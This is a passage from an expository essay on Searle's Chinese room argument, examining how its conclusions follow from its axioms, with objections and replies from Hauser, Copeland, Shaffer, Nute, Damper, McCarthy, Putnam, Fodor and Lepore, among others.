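- Programs do not suffice for semantics.
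- So programs do not suffice for minds.

This argument is valid even on the plain reading, because if all minds have semantics, a program without semantics cannot be a mind. Hauser also gives a version, which he owes to Gregory Sheridan, that leaves out semantics as well. If running a certain program is enough to understand Chinese, whatever runs it understands Chinese. Searle runs it in the room and does not understand Chinese, so running it is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the narrow form of Searle's argument in much the same way.

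Hauser finds it odd that Searle replaced a short, clearly valid argument with a longer one that looks invalid, but he sees two advantages in the longer one. First, Sheridan's version concerns only the understanding of Chinese, whereas an argument about semantics also covers beliefs and desires, since all mental states with content have semantics. Second, if critics complain that the Chinese room story depends on a doubtful intuition about the man, Searle can answer that his point about syntax is conceptual. But Hauser objects that this answer is circular, because it makes the story depend on Axiom 3, which the story was supposed to support.

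The shorter argument does without Axiom 3, but it depends entirely on what happens in the room. It assumes that any understanding produced by running the program would be the man's. Copeland denies that it must be his. When Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and so contain the whole system, Copeland imagines researchers who secretly take over part of someone's brain and use it to solve tensor equations, so that part of the person can do something the person cannot. The computer scientist Robert Damper called this scenario totally implausible in 2004, but any possible counterexample, even an implausible one, is enough for Copeland because he is denying an entailment.

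### Could richer syntax make a difference?

Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, looks for the gap in Searle's step from the man in the room to syntax in general. He extracts six facts from the story: the man knows no Chinese; he knows English; he has sets of Chinese strings; he has English rules for pairing them; he has further rules for handing strings back; and his skill matches a fluent speaker's. On Shaffer's reading, Searle argues that these facts could all hold together, and that if they could, syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

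Shaffer argues that the man in the Chinese room could fail to understand Chinese even if some syntax were sufficient for meaning. He imagines a world much like ours, except that its laws of nature make meaning emerge from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. The man's syntax is not quite rich enough for him to understand Chinese, but with richer syntax he would. Shaffer adds that emergent properties, such as liquidity, are common in nature, and that emergent meaning involves no contradiction.

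Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misread the modal scope of a major premise, meaning the range of possibilities it covers. Shaffer's example seems to depend on a weak sense of "sufficient". In his imagined world, rich syntax produces meaning because of a special law of nature. A world without that law could contain the same syntax and no meaning, so on the modal reading syntax still does not *guarantee* meaning. Searle also lets his opponents choose the program, so they can always give the man one with the richer syntax.

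Shaffer's objection would be stronger if Searle were claiming that syntax never produces meaning under the actual laws of nature, because describing a merely possible room could not establish that. Searle needs a claim of this kind for Conclusion 4 but not for Conclusion 1.

### Damper's modal reconstruction

Damper published his own reconstruction in 2006. He used a pattern that the philosopher Roy Sorensen had devised for thought experiments whose purpose is to refute a theory. Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, explain how it applies to the Chinese room. It consists of five statements, which come to roughly this:

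1. Strong AI is true.
2. If strong AI is true, a certain claim about running the Chinese program is necessarily true.
3. If that claim were true and Searle ran the program by hand, answering as a native speaker would, he would understand Chinese.
4. It is impossible that Searle understands Chinese.
5. It is possible for Searle to run the program by hand in this way.

Statement 2 is easiest to read as "whatever runs this program understands Chinese". Statement 4 also needs a charitable reading. Because Searle could have learned Chinese from lessons, it has to mean that he could not understand Chinese merely by running the program.

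According to Sorensen, the five statements contradict one another, so everyone has to give up at least one. Searle gives up statement 1. Damper used the scheme to classify the replies to Searle by the statement they reject. For example, someone who thinks no human could carry out such a program rejects statement 5, and someone who thinks the whole room understands but the man does not can reject statement 3.

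Mulder and Muller prove that the five statements do not contradict one another. Statement 3 is about what would happen if something else were the case. On David Lewis's standard account, such a statement is true if the rest of it holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where the "if" part is true. If no world where the "if" part is true is similar enough to count, the whole statement is true by default. The room might be possible but too remote from reality to count, in which case statement 3 would be true by default and all five statements could be true together.

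They close the gap with a further premise, that if A is possible, and B would be the case if A were, then B is possible too. Strong AI and the possibility of the room then imply that Searle could understand Chinese by running the program, which contradicts statement 4. Mulder and Muller cannot imagine how anyone could defend rejecting this premise, though they don't say that such a defence is impossible. Copeland came fairly close to one when he said that he had no firm intuitions about a world in which people with coloured tokens simulate a whole brain.

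Damper's version contains nothing about syntax or semantics, so it is a more elaborate argument of Sheridan's kind and doesn't answer Hauser's challenge. Shaffer's reconstruction also starts from the Chinese room story. Neither derives Conclusion 1 from anything like Axioms 1 to 3.

### Conclusion 2: bombs, dynamite and engines

Conclusion 2 is that any other system capable of causing minds would need causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains. Whether it follows trivially from Axiom 4, as Searle held from 1980 on, depends on what "equivalent" means.

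Conclusion 2 is that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains. If "equivalent" refers only to the power to cause minds, this is trivially true, because it means that whatever can cause minds must be able to cause minds. If it means equivalent in every respect, Conclusion 2 is a substantial claim, but it does not follow from Axiom 4, that brains cause minds. Brains may have more causal powers than are needed to cause minds. Hauser shows the problem with an argument of the same form. Atomic bombs cause death, so anything else that causes death must have causal powers at least equal to those of an atomic bomb. Dynamite does not have them, so dynamite cannot kill anyone.

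MacQueen (1990), in *Not a trivial consequence*, accused Searle of inferring that a condition was necessary from the fact that it was sufficient. Searle (1990) denied this and explained "equivalent" in what amounts to the trivial sense. Hauser, who recounts the exchange, wonders why, in that case, Searle wrote "(at least) equivalent". A thing either has the power to cause minds or lacks it, so nothing can have more than enough of it. The phrase suggests a quantity, such as horsepower, that brains have a lot of and computers might have too little of.

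Searle's comparison with engines also suggests a quantity. Saying that an engine needs a certain power output is more informative than saying that it must be able to drive the car, because engineers can measure its power without putting it in a car. So "equivalent causal powers" may mean an amount of "brainpower" that different kinds of system could have, which would be a requirement between the trivial and the excessive.

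Hauser finds two problems with this suggestion. First, nobody knows how to measure brainpower except by finding out whether a system has the mental abilities in question, which brings back the trivial reading. Second, inferring brainpower from a system's structure, as engineers calculate an engine's horsepower from its cylinder size and compression ratio, would not rule out computers. Even if neuroscientists found that the features that matter in brains were chemical and that electrical switching made no difference, computers could still produce minds by other means. An electric motor has no cylinders or compression ratio, but it gets plenty of horsepower from electromagnetism, which is irrelevant to how most petrol engines work.

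A believer in strong AI can therefore accept both Axiom 4 and the trivial reading of Conclusion 2.

### What Conclusions 3 and 4 need

One of the two claims in Conclusion 3 is that an artefact with a mind would have to "duplicate the specific causal powers of brains". Conclusion 2 required only equivalent powers, and Searle stressed that it left the mechanism open. The words "duplicate" and "specific" suggest that the artefact must use the brain's mechanism. If so, the claim does not follow from Axiom 4, just as the way petrol engines work does not imply that an electric car must burn petrol. If "specific causal powers" means only the power to cause minds, the claim repeats Conclusion 2.

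The other claim is that the artefact could not do this "just by running a formal program". This is Conclusion 1 applied to artefacts, and it needs no premise about brains. But "just" has two senses. Hauser observes that, in the ordinary sense, you can kill someone just by beheading them, although beheading does not logically guarantee death. Similarly, a particular machine might acquire a mind just by running a program, in the sense that its engineers would not have to do anything else to it. Conclusion 1 excludes only a program that would produce a mind in anything that ran it, so it does not exclude this case, where the machine's materials might make the difference. Searle allowed in 2002 that a certain program on certain hardware might be enough for consciousness.

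Conclusion 4 is that human brains do not produce minds solely by virtue of running a program. In the 1980 abstract, Searle called the earlier version a strict logical consequence of his two propositions. Suppose a brain did produce its mind solely by virtue of running some program. Anything else that ran the program would have everything the mind depended on, so it would have a mind too. But by Conclusion 1, something could run the program and have no mind. So brains must do something more than run a program.

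The argument requires "could" to have the same sense throughout. In Newton's physics, two bodies attract each other solely by virtue of their masses and the distance between them, yet there is no contradiction in a universe where bodies do not attract each other. Likewise, brains might produce minds solely by running a program, given our laws of nature, even if a program running without a mind is conceivable under other laws. To exclude this, Searle needs a stronger version of Conclusion 1, that something could run the program without a mind even under our laws.

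This creates a difficulty for the story of the room. Hauser notes that if its target is the claim that programs guarantee minds under any conceivable circumstances, the room only has to be conceivable, so it does not matter that no real person could work through such a program quickly or accurately enough. If the target is a claim about our laws of nature, the objection that no such room could exist has some force. Searle can replace the man with a computer made of beer cans, which physics may well permit. But then he has to say how he knows that the beer cans have no mind, and he can no longer report what it is like to do the computing himself.

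### "Programs do not guarantee minds" and "computers cannot think"

As Searle acknowledged, none of these conclusions is that computers cannot think. Hauser separates three claims: that thinking *consists in* running the right program, that computers can think, and that some already do. Conclusion 1 contradicts only the first. Hauser believes that even pocket calculators have a few mental properties, because they calculate. Someone could hold this view and accept all four of Searle's conclusions, on the readings that make them follow from the axioms.

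He thinks that Searle's wording still tempts readers to draw the further conclusion, and that they might do so in two ways. One is to start from Conclusion 2, that anything that causes minds needs causal powers equivalent to those of brains, add that no existing computer has such powers, and conclude that no existing computer has a mind. If "equivalent" has its trivial sense, the premise about computers assumes the conclusion. If it means equivalent in all respects, the premise about computers is clearly true, but Axiom 4 does not support the premise about minds. The argument seems sound only to a reader who switches between the two senses.

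Refuting strong AI does not prove that computers merely simulate thought. The names "strong AI" and "weak AI" make these sound like the only two options, but a third is that some computers think even though thinking does not consist in running a program.

To show that computers cannot think, Searle would also need the premise that nothing about a computer except its program could help give it a mind. Conclusions 1 to 4 do not establish this premise, and his own remarks about hardware are consistent with its being false.

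| Conclusion | Reading on which it follows | How strong it then is |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion 1 (programs and minds) | No formal property guarantees semantics, and minds necessarily have semantics. | It refutes strong AI for every program. It leaves open whether any particular computer thinks. |
| Conclusion 2 (equivalent powers) | "Equivalent causal powers" means the power to cause minds. | It is a truism that excludes no kind of machine. |
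| Conclusion 3 (artificial minds) | "Specific causal powers" means the power to cause minds, and "just by running a program" means in any machine that runs it. | It adds nothing to Conclusions 1 and 2. It allows a machine to have a mind because of its program and its hardware together. |
| Conclusion 4 (human brains) | Brains cause minds, and a program could run without a mind under our own laws of nature. | Brains need something besides a program. This could be their chemistry, their speed or their links to the world, and they may still run programs. |

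## Is the third axiom a truth of logic, or an assumption?

On the reading that makes the derivation valid, the argument depends almost entirely on Axiom 3. The Churchlands complained that Searle had assumed it. Searle replied that he had not spent much time arguing for it, because "I take it as a logical truth."

### When a premise begs the question

Anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument is committed to its conclusion, whether or not they have noticed, so counting this as a fault would make every valid argument faulty.

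A valid argument begs the question when one of its premises can be justified only by first settling the point in dispute. Suppose two people disagree about whether whales are mammals, and one argues that they are not, because no sea animal is a mammal and whales are sea animals. Nobody could find out whether the first premise is true without first settling the case of whales. A detective might instead reason that the thief left by the door or the window, that someone had bolted the door from the inside, and that the thief therefore left by the window. This argument is also valid, but someone who doubts its conclusion can check the bolt without having any opinion about the window.

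The two arguments have the same logical form but differ in the reasons available for their premises. So the Churchlands need to do more than point out that Axiom 3 contradicts the guiding assumption of classical AI. Any refutation has to include something its target would deny, and if that alone begged the question, no refutation could succeed. The charge of begging the question succeeds only if someone undecided about strong AI could accept none of Searle's reasons for the axiom. He appeals to the definitions of the words, the story of the room, and the fact that people can interpret the same symbols in different ways.

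### Truth by definition

Searle says that Axiom 3 is true by definition "at one level", since formal elements are those with no intrinsic meaning. On this definition the axiom is hard to deny. But Axiom 1 must then use "formal" in the same sense, so it becomes the claim that a program's symbols have no meaning of their own. Believers in strong AI deny this claim about the right program when it is running.

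Computationalists usually use "formal" in a different sense, for rules that do not mention what the symbols mean, as in the example of a child adding in columns. Georges Rey, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complains that people keep missing this point. He writes that the objects a computation works on "can and standardly do possess a semantics," although the semantics plays no part in specifying them.

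| What "formal" means | Axiom 1 (programs are formal) | Axiom 3 (syntax does not suffice) |
|---|---|---|
| Having no meaning of its own | Disputed | True, or nearly so, by definition |
| Following rules that do not mention meaning | True by definition | Disputed |

Whichever meaning we choose, one axiom is easy to accept and the other is disputed. Both seem easy to accept only if we change the meaning between them.

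Even on Searle's definition, Axiom 3 is not quite trivial, because the definition is about single elements and the axiom is about what they can do together. A glass of water is liquid although no single molecule in it is. Presumably no single neuron is thinking about the last presidential election, although Searle holds that a brain made of neurons can. If a lack of meaning in the parts ruled out meaning in the whole, brains would have no meaning. Searle would answer that neurons have causal powers that symbols lack. That may be right, but it is a claim about causes and does not follow from any definition of "syntax".

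Searle's test for a logical truth is that anyone who tries to imagine its opposite runs into inconsistencies. The test works for "no bachelor is married," since a married bachelor would be both married and unmarried. When Searle applies it to Axiom 3, he imagines some undetected Chinese thinking in the room and asks what would make it *Chinese* thinking. This is a good question, but it doesn't reveal a contradiction, and his opponents can answer it by pointing to, for example, the relations among the symbols or the symbols' links to the world.

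Stevan Harnad, an ally of Searle's, also resisted the idea that the axiom was obvious. He agreed that symbol manipulation alone does not make a mind, but in *Harnad responds* he denied that anyone could simply see this about a running system, because "nothing is obvious in the area of semantics." He remarked that Searle could not imagine how a gymful of boys could think, and that he himself could not imagine how a lump of neurons could.

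### What the room can support

If definitions do not establish Axiom 3, the Chinese room might. But it can do so only if nothing in the example understands Chinese, and Searle describes only a man who doesn't. The man's lack of understanding does not by itself show that the whole system lacks it. Copeland illustrates this with a company that sells pyjamas to Korea, although its cleaner never has.

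Copeland accepts that if the man memorises the rules, and so contains the whole system, the argument becomes valid once we add the principle that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it. Searle uses this principle but does not defend it. A counterexample is a captive whose brain tissue researchers secretly use for calculations that he says he cannot do. Searle might reply that if part of the captive's brain does the calculations, then the captive does them too, whatever he says. But then the captive's sincere denial would be worthless as evidence, and Searle treats the man's sincere denial that he understands Chinese as conclusive.

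Copeland doesn't claim that the room understands anything, and he thinks Schank's program did not. Robert Damper found the comparison with companies unfair, because a company can hold assets in Japan only because the law created it to stand in for a person, and nothing similar is true of the room. This would be a serious objection if Copeland were trying to show that the room probably understands Chinese, but he is arguing only that the facts about the man leave the question open.

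Damper also doubts that the man's case is as clear as Searle supposes. Damper learned his multiplication tables by rote, and the more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt he understood multiplication. He admits that a child at school, unlike the man in the room, has a teacher and knows what the problems are about. Still, his example makes it less obvious that someone who had memorised and used a vast body of rules would go on finding them meaningless.

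Hauser bases his charge of circularity on a comparison of Searle's texts. In 1990 Searle said that the Chinese room had "demonstrated" the point he then called Axiom 3. In 1988, answering the complaint that he relied on an intuition about the man in the room, he wrote that the story merely reminds us of a conceptual truth. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* he said that the argument "rests on" the logical truth that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Hauser concludes that Searle uses the room to support the axiom and the axiom to support his account of the room.

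Searle could avoid the circle by treating the story only as a reminder, but then Axiom 3 would need a separate proof. A diagram can help a student see that a theorem is true without proving it, but the theorem has a proof elsewhere.

Others have drawn a different conclusion from Searle's about people who follow rules blindly. Hauser recalls that during the Second World War, members of the Women's Royal Naval Service deciphered German naval messages using procedures Turing had devised, without knowing what the work was for. Turing conjectured that they, and the machines that later replaced them, were doing something intellectual without being aware of it. This doesn't refute Searle, since deciphering a message may require only producing the plain text, but it does show that a thoughtful observer need not share his reaction.

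### One circuit, two readings

In Searle's argument from reinterpretation, the man in the Chinese room gets bored and decides that his symbols stand for chess moves, while someone at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Searle thinks nothing about the symbols makes either reader wrong, and concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own. This argument does not depend on what the man would say about himself.

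Block's gate, which computes AND or OR depending on which voltage counts as "true", is a small example of this. The table gives both readings of such a gate, with 5 volts as the high voltage and 0 volts as the low one.

| Input A | Input B | Output | If high means "true" | If low means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
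| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |

A reader who takes high as "true" sees AND in the fourth column, and another who takes low as "true" sees OR in the fifth.

The blog post *Interpreting AND as OR* (Logos Con Carne, 2019) objects that the second reader has only turned the table upside down. This does not count against Searle, who agrees that the gate itself does not change. The post also suggests that the wiring of a whole circuit, with its inputs and outputs, might leave just one correct reading. This point is more interesting, because a single gate has very little structure that could rule out a reading.

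Size alone does not settle how a system's symbols should be interpreted. Suppose a circuit adds two numbers from 0 to 7, each written as three binary digits, and gives the answer in four digits. To add 2 and 3, it receives 010 and 011 and produces 0101, which is 5. A reader who takes every high voltage as 0 and every low one as 1 sees 101 and 100 go in and 1010 come out, so 5 and 4 have produced 10. Under this reading, the circuit adds two numbers and then adds 1, and it gives the right answer for every pair of inputs. Swapping the 0s and 1s turns the inputs *A* and *B* into 7 − *A* and 7 − *B*, and the output *A* + *B* into 15 − (*A* + *B*), which always equals (7 − *A*) + (7 − *B*) + 1.

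Both readings of the circuit are about numbers, however. Searle claimed that a Chinese conversation could just as well be about chess.

### McCarthy's letter

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought this claim was false. In *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), he wrote that Searle had "inadvertently made a statement capable of being empirically tested." He meant the passage about chess and the stock market, which he took to imply that the same page of characters could record both a conversation in Chinese and a chess game in another language. He found Axiom 3 itself vague.

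McCarthy's main evidence came from codebreaking. In a simple substitution cipher, the writer replaces each letter with another throughout the message. A three-letter message could be "cat", "dog" or hundreds of other words. In a longer message the same letters recur, and every guess about a letter has to work wherever that letter appears. He says that English messages of more than about 20 letters generally have only one solution.

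We can check his figure with a standard calculation from information theory. There are about 4 × 10^26 ways to rearrange the alphabet, so singling one out takes about 88 bits of information. A letter could carry at most 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. The other 3.7 bits are available for eliminating wrong guesses, so the codebreaker needs about 24 letters (88 ÷ 3.7). McCarthy expected Chinese to need more, but no more than a few hundred characters.

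McCarthy applies the same reasoning to Searle's example. Suppose someone reads a Chinese sentence as a stock-market prediction in which the character for "dog" means IBM, and finds meanings for the other characters that make the sentence sensible. Those characters must keep their new meanings in later sentences, and the interpretation soon fails. A more complicated invented language could make it work, but the rules of that language would almost certainly be as long as the conversation. McCarthy challenged Searle to take a page of conversation from a Chinese novel and devise a language in which it was a stock-market prediction.

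McCarthy is right about Searle's example as Searle wrote it. If an interpretation must be simple and make sense from beginning to end, the number of possible interpretations is limited. But this result is weaker than it seems, because a codebreaker already knows English and a great deal about what people write to one another. The solution is unique among the messages that such a person would recognise as sensible. It does not follow that the cipher text would have a meaning if no one had such knowledge.

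In another draft of the letter, McCarthy asks how a child whose parent points at a dog and says "doggie" works out that the word means the dog and not the finger. He answers that speech, gesture and situation, repeated many times, together have essentially one interpretation. This is a plausible account of how children learn, but it relies on a situation that includes the dog itself. It therefore supports the philosophers who think that meaning comes from links to the world, and they can accept Axiom 3.

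### Putnam's permutations

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam described rival interpretations of a language that no amount of text could eliminate. His argument starts with an ordinary interpretation and rearranges which things the words refer to.

Suppose that a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. Pair the cat with the cherry and the mat with the tree, and pair everything else in the world with itself. Now reinterpret the language as follows:

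- Each name refers to the partner of the thing it used to refer to, so "the cat" names the cherry and "the mat" names the tree.
- Each description is true of a thing if the old description was true of its partner, so "asleep" is now true of whatever has a sleeping partner.
- Words for relations, such as "on", change in the same way.

If the cat is asleep, "the cat is asleep" is true on the old reading. It is also true on the new reading, where it is about the cherry, because the cherry's partner is asleep. "The cherry is asleep" is false on both readings, because on the new one it is about the cat, whose partner, the cherry, is not asleep. The two changes always cancel out. Sentences with "every" or "some" also keep their truth values, because each thing has exactly one partner.

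Any other one-to-one pairing or reshuffling of the things in the world would work too. The symbols, the true sentences and the valid inferences all stay the same, but the words refer to different things. McCarthy's objection does not apply here, because the new reading never breaks down in a later sentence and its rules don't get longer as the text does.

Hauser traces Putnam's argument and related ones to the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem in logic. The theorem implies that any consistent theory in the standard language of logic has an interpretation on which it is true of the whole numbers, whatever the theory was meant to be about.

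An obvious response is that the new meaning of "asleep" is absurd. David Lewis developed this into a theory on which words tend to refer to natural properties, such as being asleep, rather than artificial ones, such as having a sleeping partner. If Lewis is right, the world's division into natural kinds helps to determine what words mean. Causal theorists can say that cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word "cat". Both responses add something to the symbols and the rules for manipulating them.

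This makes the permutation argument the best support for Axiom 3, if "semantics" includes what words refer to. It doesn't depend on a definition of "formal" or on a judgement about what the man in the room understands, and a person with no view about strong AI could be convinced by it. It doesn't work against the narrower kind of conceptual role semantics, on which a symbol's meaning is its role inside the system, because the permutation doesn't change any symbol's role.

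### Would brains lose their meaning too?

Putnam's argument applies to brains as well as computers if neurons represent the world by firing in certain patterns, because we can reinterpret those patterns in the same way. So if the existence of rival interpretations showed that a system had no meaning of its own, it would show that brains have none either, which would contradict Axiom 2.

Hauser presses this point with the example of a cherry farmer's spreadsheet. In practice, nobody doubts that the spreadsheet's entries for cherries and trees refer to cherries and trees, or that the farmer's words do in conversation. In theory, one can raise the same doubts about the spreadsheet, the conversation and the farmer's own thoughts.

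Searle thought the human case was different. He found it absurd to say that there is no fact about what a person means by "rabbit", and he used this absurdity against philosophers who tried to explain meaning through outward behaviour alone. In his view, people know from their own experience what they mean. Hauser replies that experience does not settle the matter. In W. V. O. Quine's example, seeing a rabbit is exactly like seeing rabbit parts that are still attached to one another, so the experience alone cannot determine which of the two a person's word refers to.

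Searle can be confident that brains give thoughts definite meanings without explaining how they do it. He can argue that the formal pattern of a brain fits many interpretations, that a person's thoughts nevertheless have one meaning, and that brains must therefore have something besides a formal pattern. This argument is reasonable, but a running computer also has something besides a formal pattern, since it consists of hardware in particular surroundings. The argument shows that the pattern is not enough, but not whether the rest of the machine supplies what is missing.

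Searle also gives too little support for his inference from "people can read the symbols in other ways" to "the symbols have no intrinsic semantics." A spy could use a love letter as a code for troop movements, but its writer would still have meant it as a love letter.

### Shaffer's world again

Michael Shaffer tries to show, without assuming that strong AI is true, that Axiom 3 is unproved. He thinks Searle begs the question by calling the axiom a logical truth, and that Searle's opponents also beg it when they say that the room must understand Chinese because its workings match a Chinese speaker's. He therefore claims only that syntax *could* suffice for meaning, as it does in a world he imagines where meaning emerges from rich enough syntax.

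Donald Nute objected that Shaffer had misunderstood what Axiom 3 requires. *On a Modal Version of the Chinese Room Argument* (Feng 2020, in Chinese) explains the disagreement. Shaffer takes Searle to mean that semantics *never* arises from syntax, so one possible world where it does would refute Searle. Nute takes him to mean that it does not *always* arise, so Searle needs only one possible world that has the syntax without the semantics.

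Feng thinks Nute is right about this, because "A is sufficient for B" means that B accompanies A in every possible world. But correcting Shaffer's reading of the claim does not show that the claim is true. Nute would have to give some reason to think there is a possible world with the right syntax and no semantics, and Feng finds none in the paper.

Shaffer's own example faces a similar difficulty. A special law of nature would not make syntax sufficient for meaning in this strict sense. If syntax really is sufficient for meaning in his world, then meaning accompanies syntax in every possible world, including ours, because in the usual logic of possibility whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. Shaffer would then be assuming that Axiom 3 is false just by supposing that his world is possible.

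Shaffer says that emergent meaning involves no contradiction, but Feng points out that failing to find a contradiction is not the same as knowing that there is none. Mathematicians may see no contradiction in either a conjecture about the whole numbers or its denial, yet one of the two is impossible. Feng finds the same fault in an argument for God's existence that starts from the premise that a necessarily existing perfect being is possible. Anyone undecided about the conclusion should be equally undecided about that premise.

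The same lesson applies to Searle, because "something could have the right syntax and no semantics" is the negation of "the right syntax is sufficient for semantics." Someone who doubts the second claim because it rests on imagination should ask for more than imagination in support of the first. Searle describes his room in detail, but his critics dispute the detail that matters, that nothing in it understands Chinese.

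### What evidence would bear on Axiom 3

If Axiom 3 is not a truth of logic, a successful theory of meaning could count against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jerome Wakefield, following Ned Block, holds that a computational account of meaning is a scientific theory, not an analysis of what people ordinarily mean by "meaning". It is therefore supported by what it explains, and need not agree with intuitions about the Chinese room. Such a theory would have to explain, for example, how a thinker can mistake a hedgehog for a kiwi, and how thoughts about kiwis lead to actions involving them.

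If computational organisation fully explained all this, we would have good reason to say that meaning *is* a kind of computational organisation, as water is H2O. Many philosophers think that such an identity, if true, is true in every possible world, although nobody could discover it by reflecting on the words. So a scientific discovery could refute even a claim about what is possible, which is the most useful lesson of the luminous room. Wakefield himself thinks that computational accounts suffer from a "pernicious indeterminacy". If he is right and the problem has no computational solution, that is evidence for Axiom 3.

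Cases where two systems run the same program but their states mean different things would also support the axiom. Externalists believe there are such cases, like the two robots that see different species of bird. Their theories are good evidence for Axiom 3 to the extent that they explain meaning well, and they don't presuppose that machines cannot think.

McCarthy proposed a test in which a scientist examines the memory of a program that converses in Chinese and matches structures in it with Chinese characters, beliefs about the world and goals. If the program mostly does what it "believes" will achieve its "goals", the scientist has an explanation of its behaviour. McCarthy thought a substantially different assignment was about as unlikely to explain the behaviour equally well as all the air in a room was to collect at one end. He admitted that this was no challenge to Searle in 1990, because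 no program could then hold a sensible general conversation, but programs now can.

McCarthy thought we could choose whether to say that such a program "really has" its beliefs, but added that we have no better basis for ascribing beliefs to one another. Searle disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that once we know a machine's processing is syntactic, this outweighs anything in its behaviour. But he needs Axiom 3 to draw that conclusion. If he uses the axiom to dismiss every apparent counterexample, he cannot also count the lack of counterexamples as evidence for it.

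In 2002, Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt tried to separate the logical question from the empirical one. They accepted that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the thesis that a program that passes the Turing test *necessarily* understands. But they defended "empirical strong AI", the thesis that a computer can be programmed to convincingly meet the ordinary criteria for understanding. As evidence, they cited three existing programs that they said had learned what words apply to by associating them with things detected through the senses.

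Those programs relied on sensory links as well as syntax, so they could understand words without contradicting Axiom 3. A direct test would compare systems running the same program with different connections to the world, or none, and would need a way to tell whether their states meant the same thing. An externalist and a conceptual role theorist would disagree about the result even if they knew every physical fact about the machines.

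## What "semantics" means in the argument

Externalists and conceptual role theorists disagree partly because they use "meaning" for different things. Searle's derivation has a similar problem with "semantics", which can refer to any of three things:

- Content: a state is about something. A pattern of activity in a spider's nervous system might represent where a fly is in the web, whether or not the spider understands anything.
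- Understanding: a subject grasps the content. A woman who speaks Chinese still understands the language during a dreamless sleep, although at that moment she is aware of nothing.
- Awareness: someone consciously experiences the meaning, as people do when they follow a conversation.

Searle accepts that content and consciousness do not always occur together. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he holds that a pain is conscious without being about anything, and that someone's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is about something even when they aren't thinking of it. But he also thinks that nothing could have content without some connection to consciousness.

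### Intrinsic, derived and "as-if" intentionality

Some early critics objected that the symbols the man in the Chinese room handles are Chinese characters, which have meanings whether or not he can read them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle answered that any meaning they have exists only in the minds of people such as the Chinese speakers outside the room. His argument was about intrinsic intentionality, the aboutness that a person's thoughts have on their own. Words, maps and pictures have derived intentionality, which they get from the people who use them.

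*The Rediscovery of the Mind* uses three sentences about thirst to distinguish intrinsic, derived and "as-if" intentionality. Someone who says "I am thirsty" after a day without a drink reports a real desire to drink, which has intrinsic intentionality. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really does mean that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Calling a dry lawn thirsty is figurative, since the lawn is merely in a condition that would make a person thirsty. Searle does not count this "as-if" intentionality as intentionality.

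He thinks we also speak figuratively when we say that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature. He quotes a 1988 pharmacology article that calls the gut "a highly intelligent organ" and describes it as making decisions. He argues that anyone who takes such language literally must also accept that a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth, and therefore that everything in the universe has a mind.

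The distinction does not by itself show that machines lack intrinsic intentionality. Searle stipulates that "intrinsic" means real, as opposed to figurative or borrowed. He adds that people can accept the distinction even if they think content depends on relations to outside objects, a view he rejects. An externalist can therefore say that a robot's kiwi state has intrinsic intentionality, because it is about kiwis regardless of how anyone interprets it. The distinction makes Axiom 3 more precise, as the claim that syntax is not sufficient for *intrinsic* intentionality, but it gives no reason to believe the axiom.

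### Why Searle ties meaning to consciousness

In the same year as the derivation, Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, argued that every unconscious mental state must be accessible in principle to consciousness. He called this the connection principle. The version in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* runs roughly as follows:

1. Only intrinsic intentionality is genuinely mental, and some unconscious states have it. We mean it literally when we say that a sleeping man believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado.
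2. Every intentional state presents its object under some aspects and not others, which Searle calls its aspectual shape. A man may want water without wanting H2O.
3. Facts about behaviour or neurons do not constitute this difference. For example, anyone who looks for water is also looking for H2O.
4. While the man is in a dreamless sleep, only facts about his neurons can make it true that he has the belief.
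5. So the sleeping man's belief has an aspectual shape only because his neurons are capable of causing a conscious thought with that shape.

On this view, we call a brain state an unconscious belief because of what it can cause, much as we call a substance a poison. Repression or brain damage may keep the belief from ever becoming conscious, but it must be the kind of state that could. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, pointed out a surprising consequence for the linguist Noam Chomsky's proposal that children learn grammar with the help of an inborn mechanism. Since this mechanism cannot produce conscious thoughts of its own rules, on this view it contains only physical processes, not unconscious mental rules.

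The claim that neural facts do not constitute aspectual shape is open to doubt. Searle says that even with a perfect science of the brain, we would have to *infer* from the neurons that the man wants water and not H2O. But water is H2O even though chemists had to infer that too. A conceptual role theorist can add that the desire is for water because it is connected in the man's mind with rivers and taps but not with hydrogen.

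Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, object that Searle's only argument for distinguishing real intentionality from the imitation by potential consciousness is that he can think of no other difference. They say he has not explained why the difference could not be something else, such as relative humidity. They also doubt that every unconscious state could have been conscious. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you can often guess its first letter and number of syllables, so something in you already represents it. Once you remember the word, the effects on your thought and speech are very different, so the conscious state may not be the same as the unconscious one. They compare a whisper and a shout, which can have the same content although some whispers could not have been shouts.

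Fodor and Lepore call this a technical objection, and it weakens Searle's case against Chomsky more than his case against strong AI. The case against strong AI needs only the weaker claim that a creature that can never be conscious has no intentional states. Fodor and Lepore find that claim plausible, though they think nobody has explained why it would be true.

The derivation needs some such claim if its support comes from what the man in the room is aware of. His ignorance shows at most that running a program need not make anyone consciously understand Chinese, whereas Axiom 2 is about contents. Searle could connect the two with a different argument:

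- No program guarantees a capacity for consciousness.
- Nothing has mental contents without a capacity for consciousness.
- So no program guarantees mental contents.

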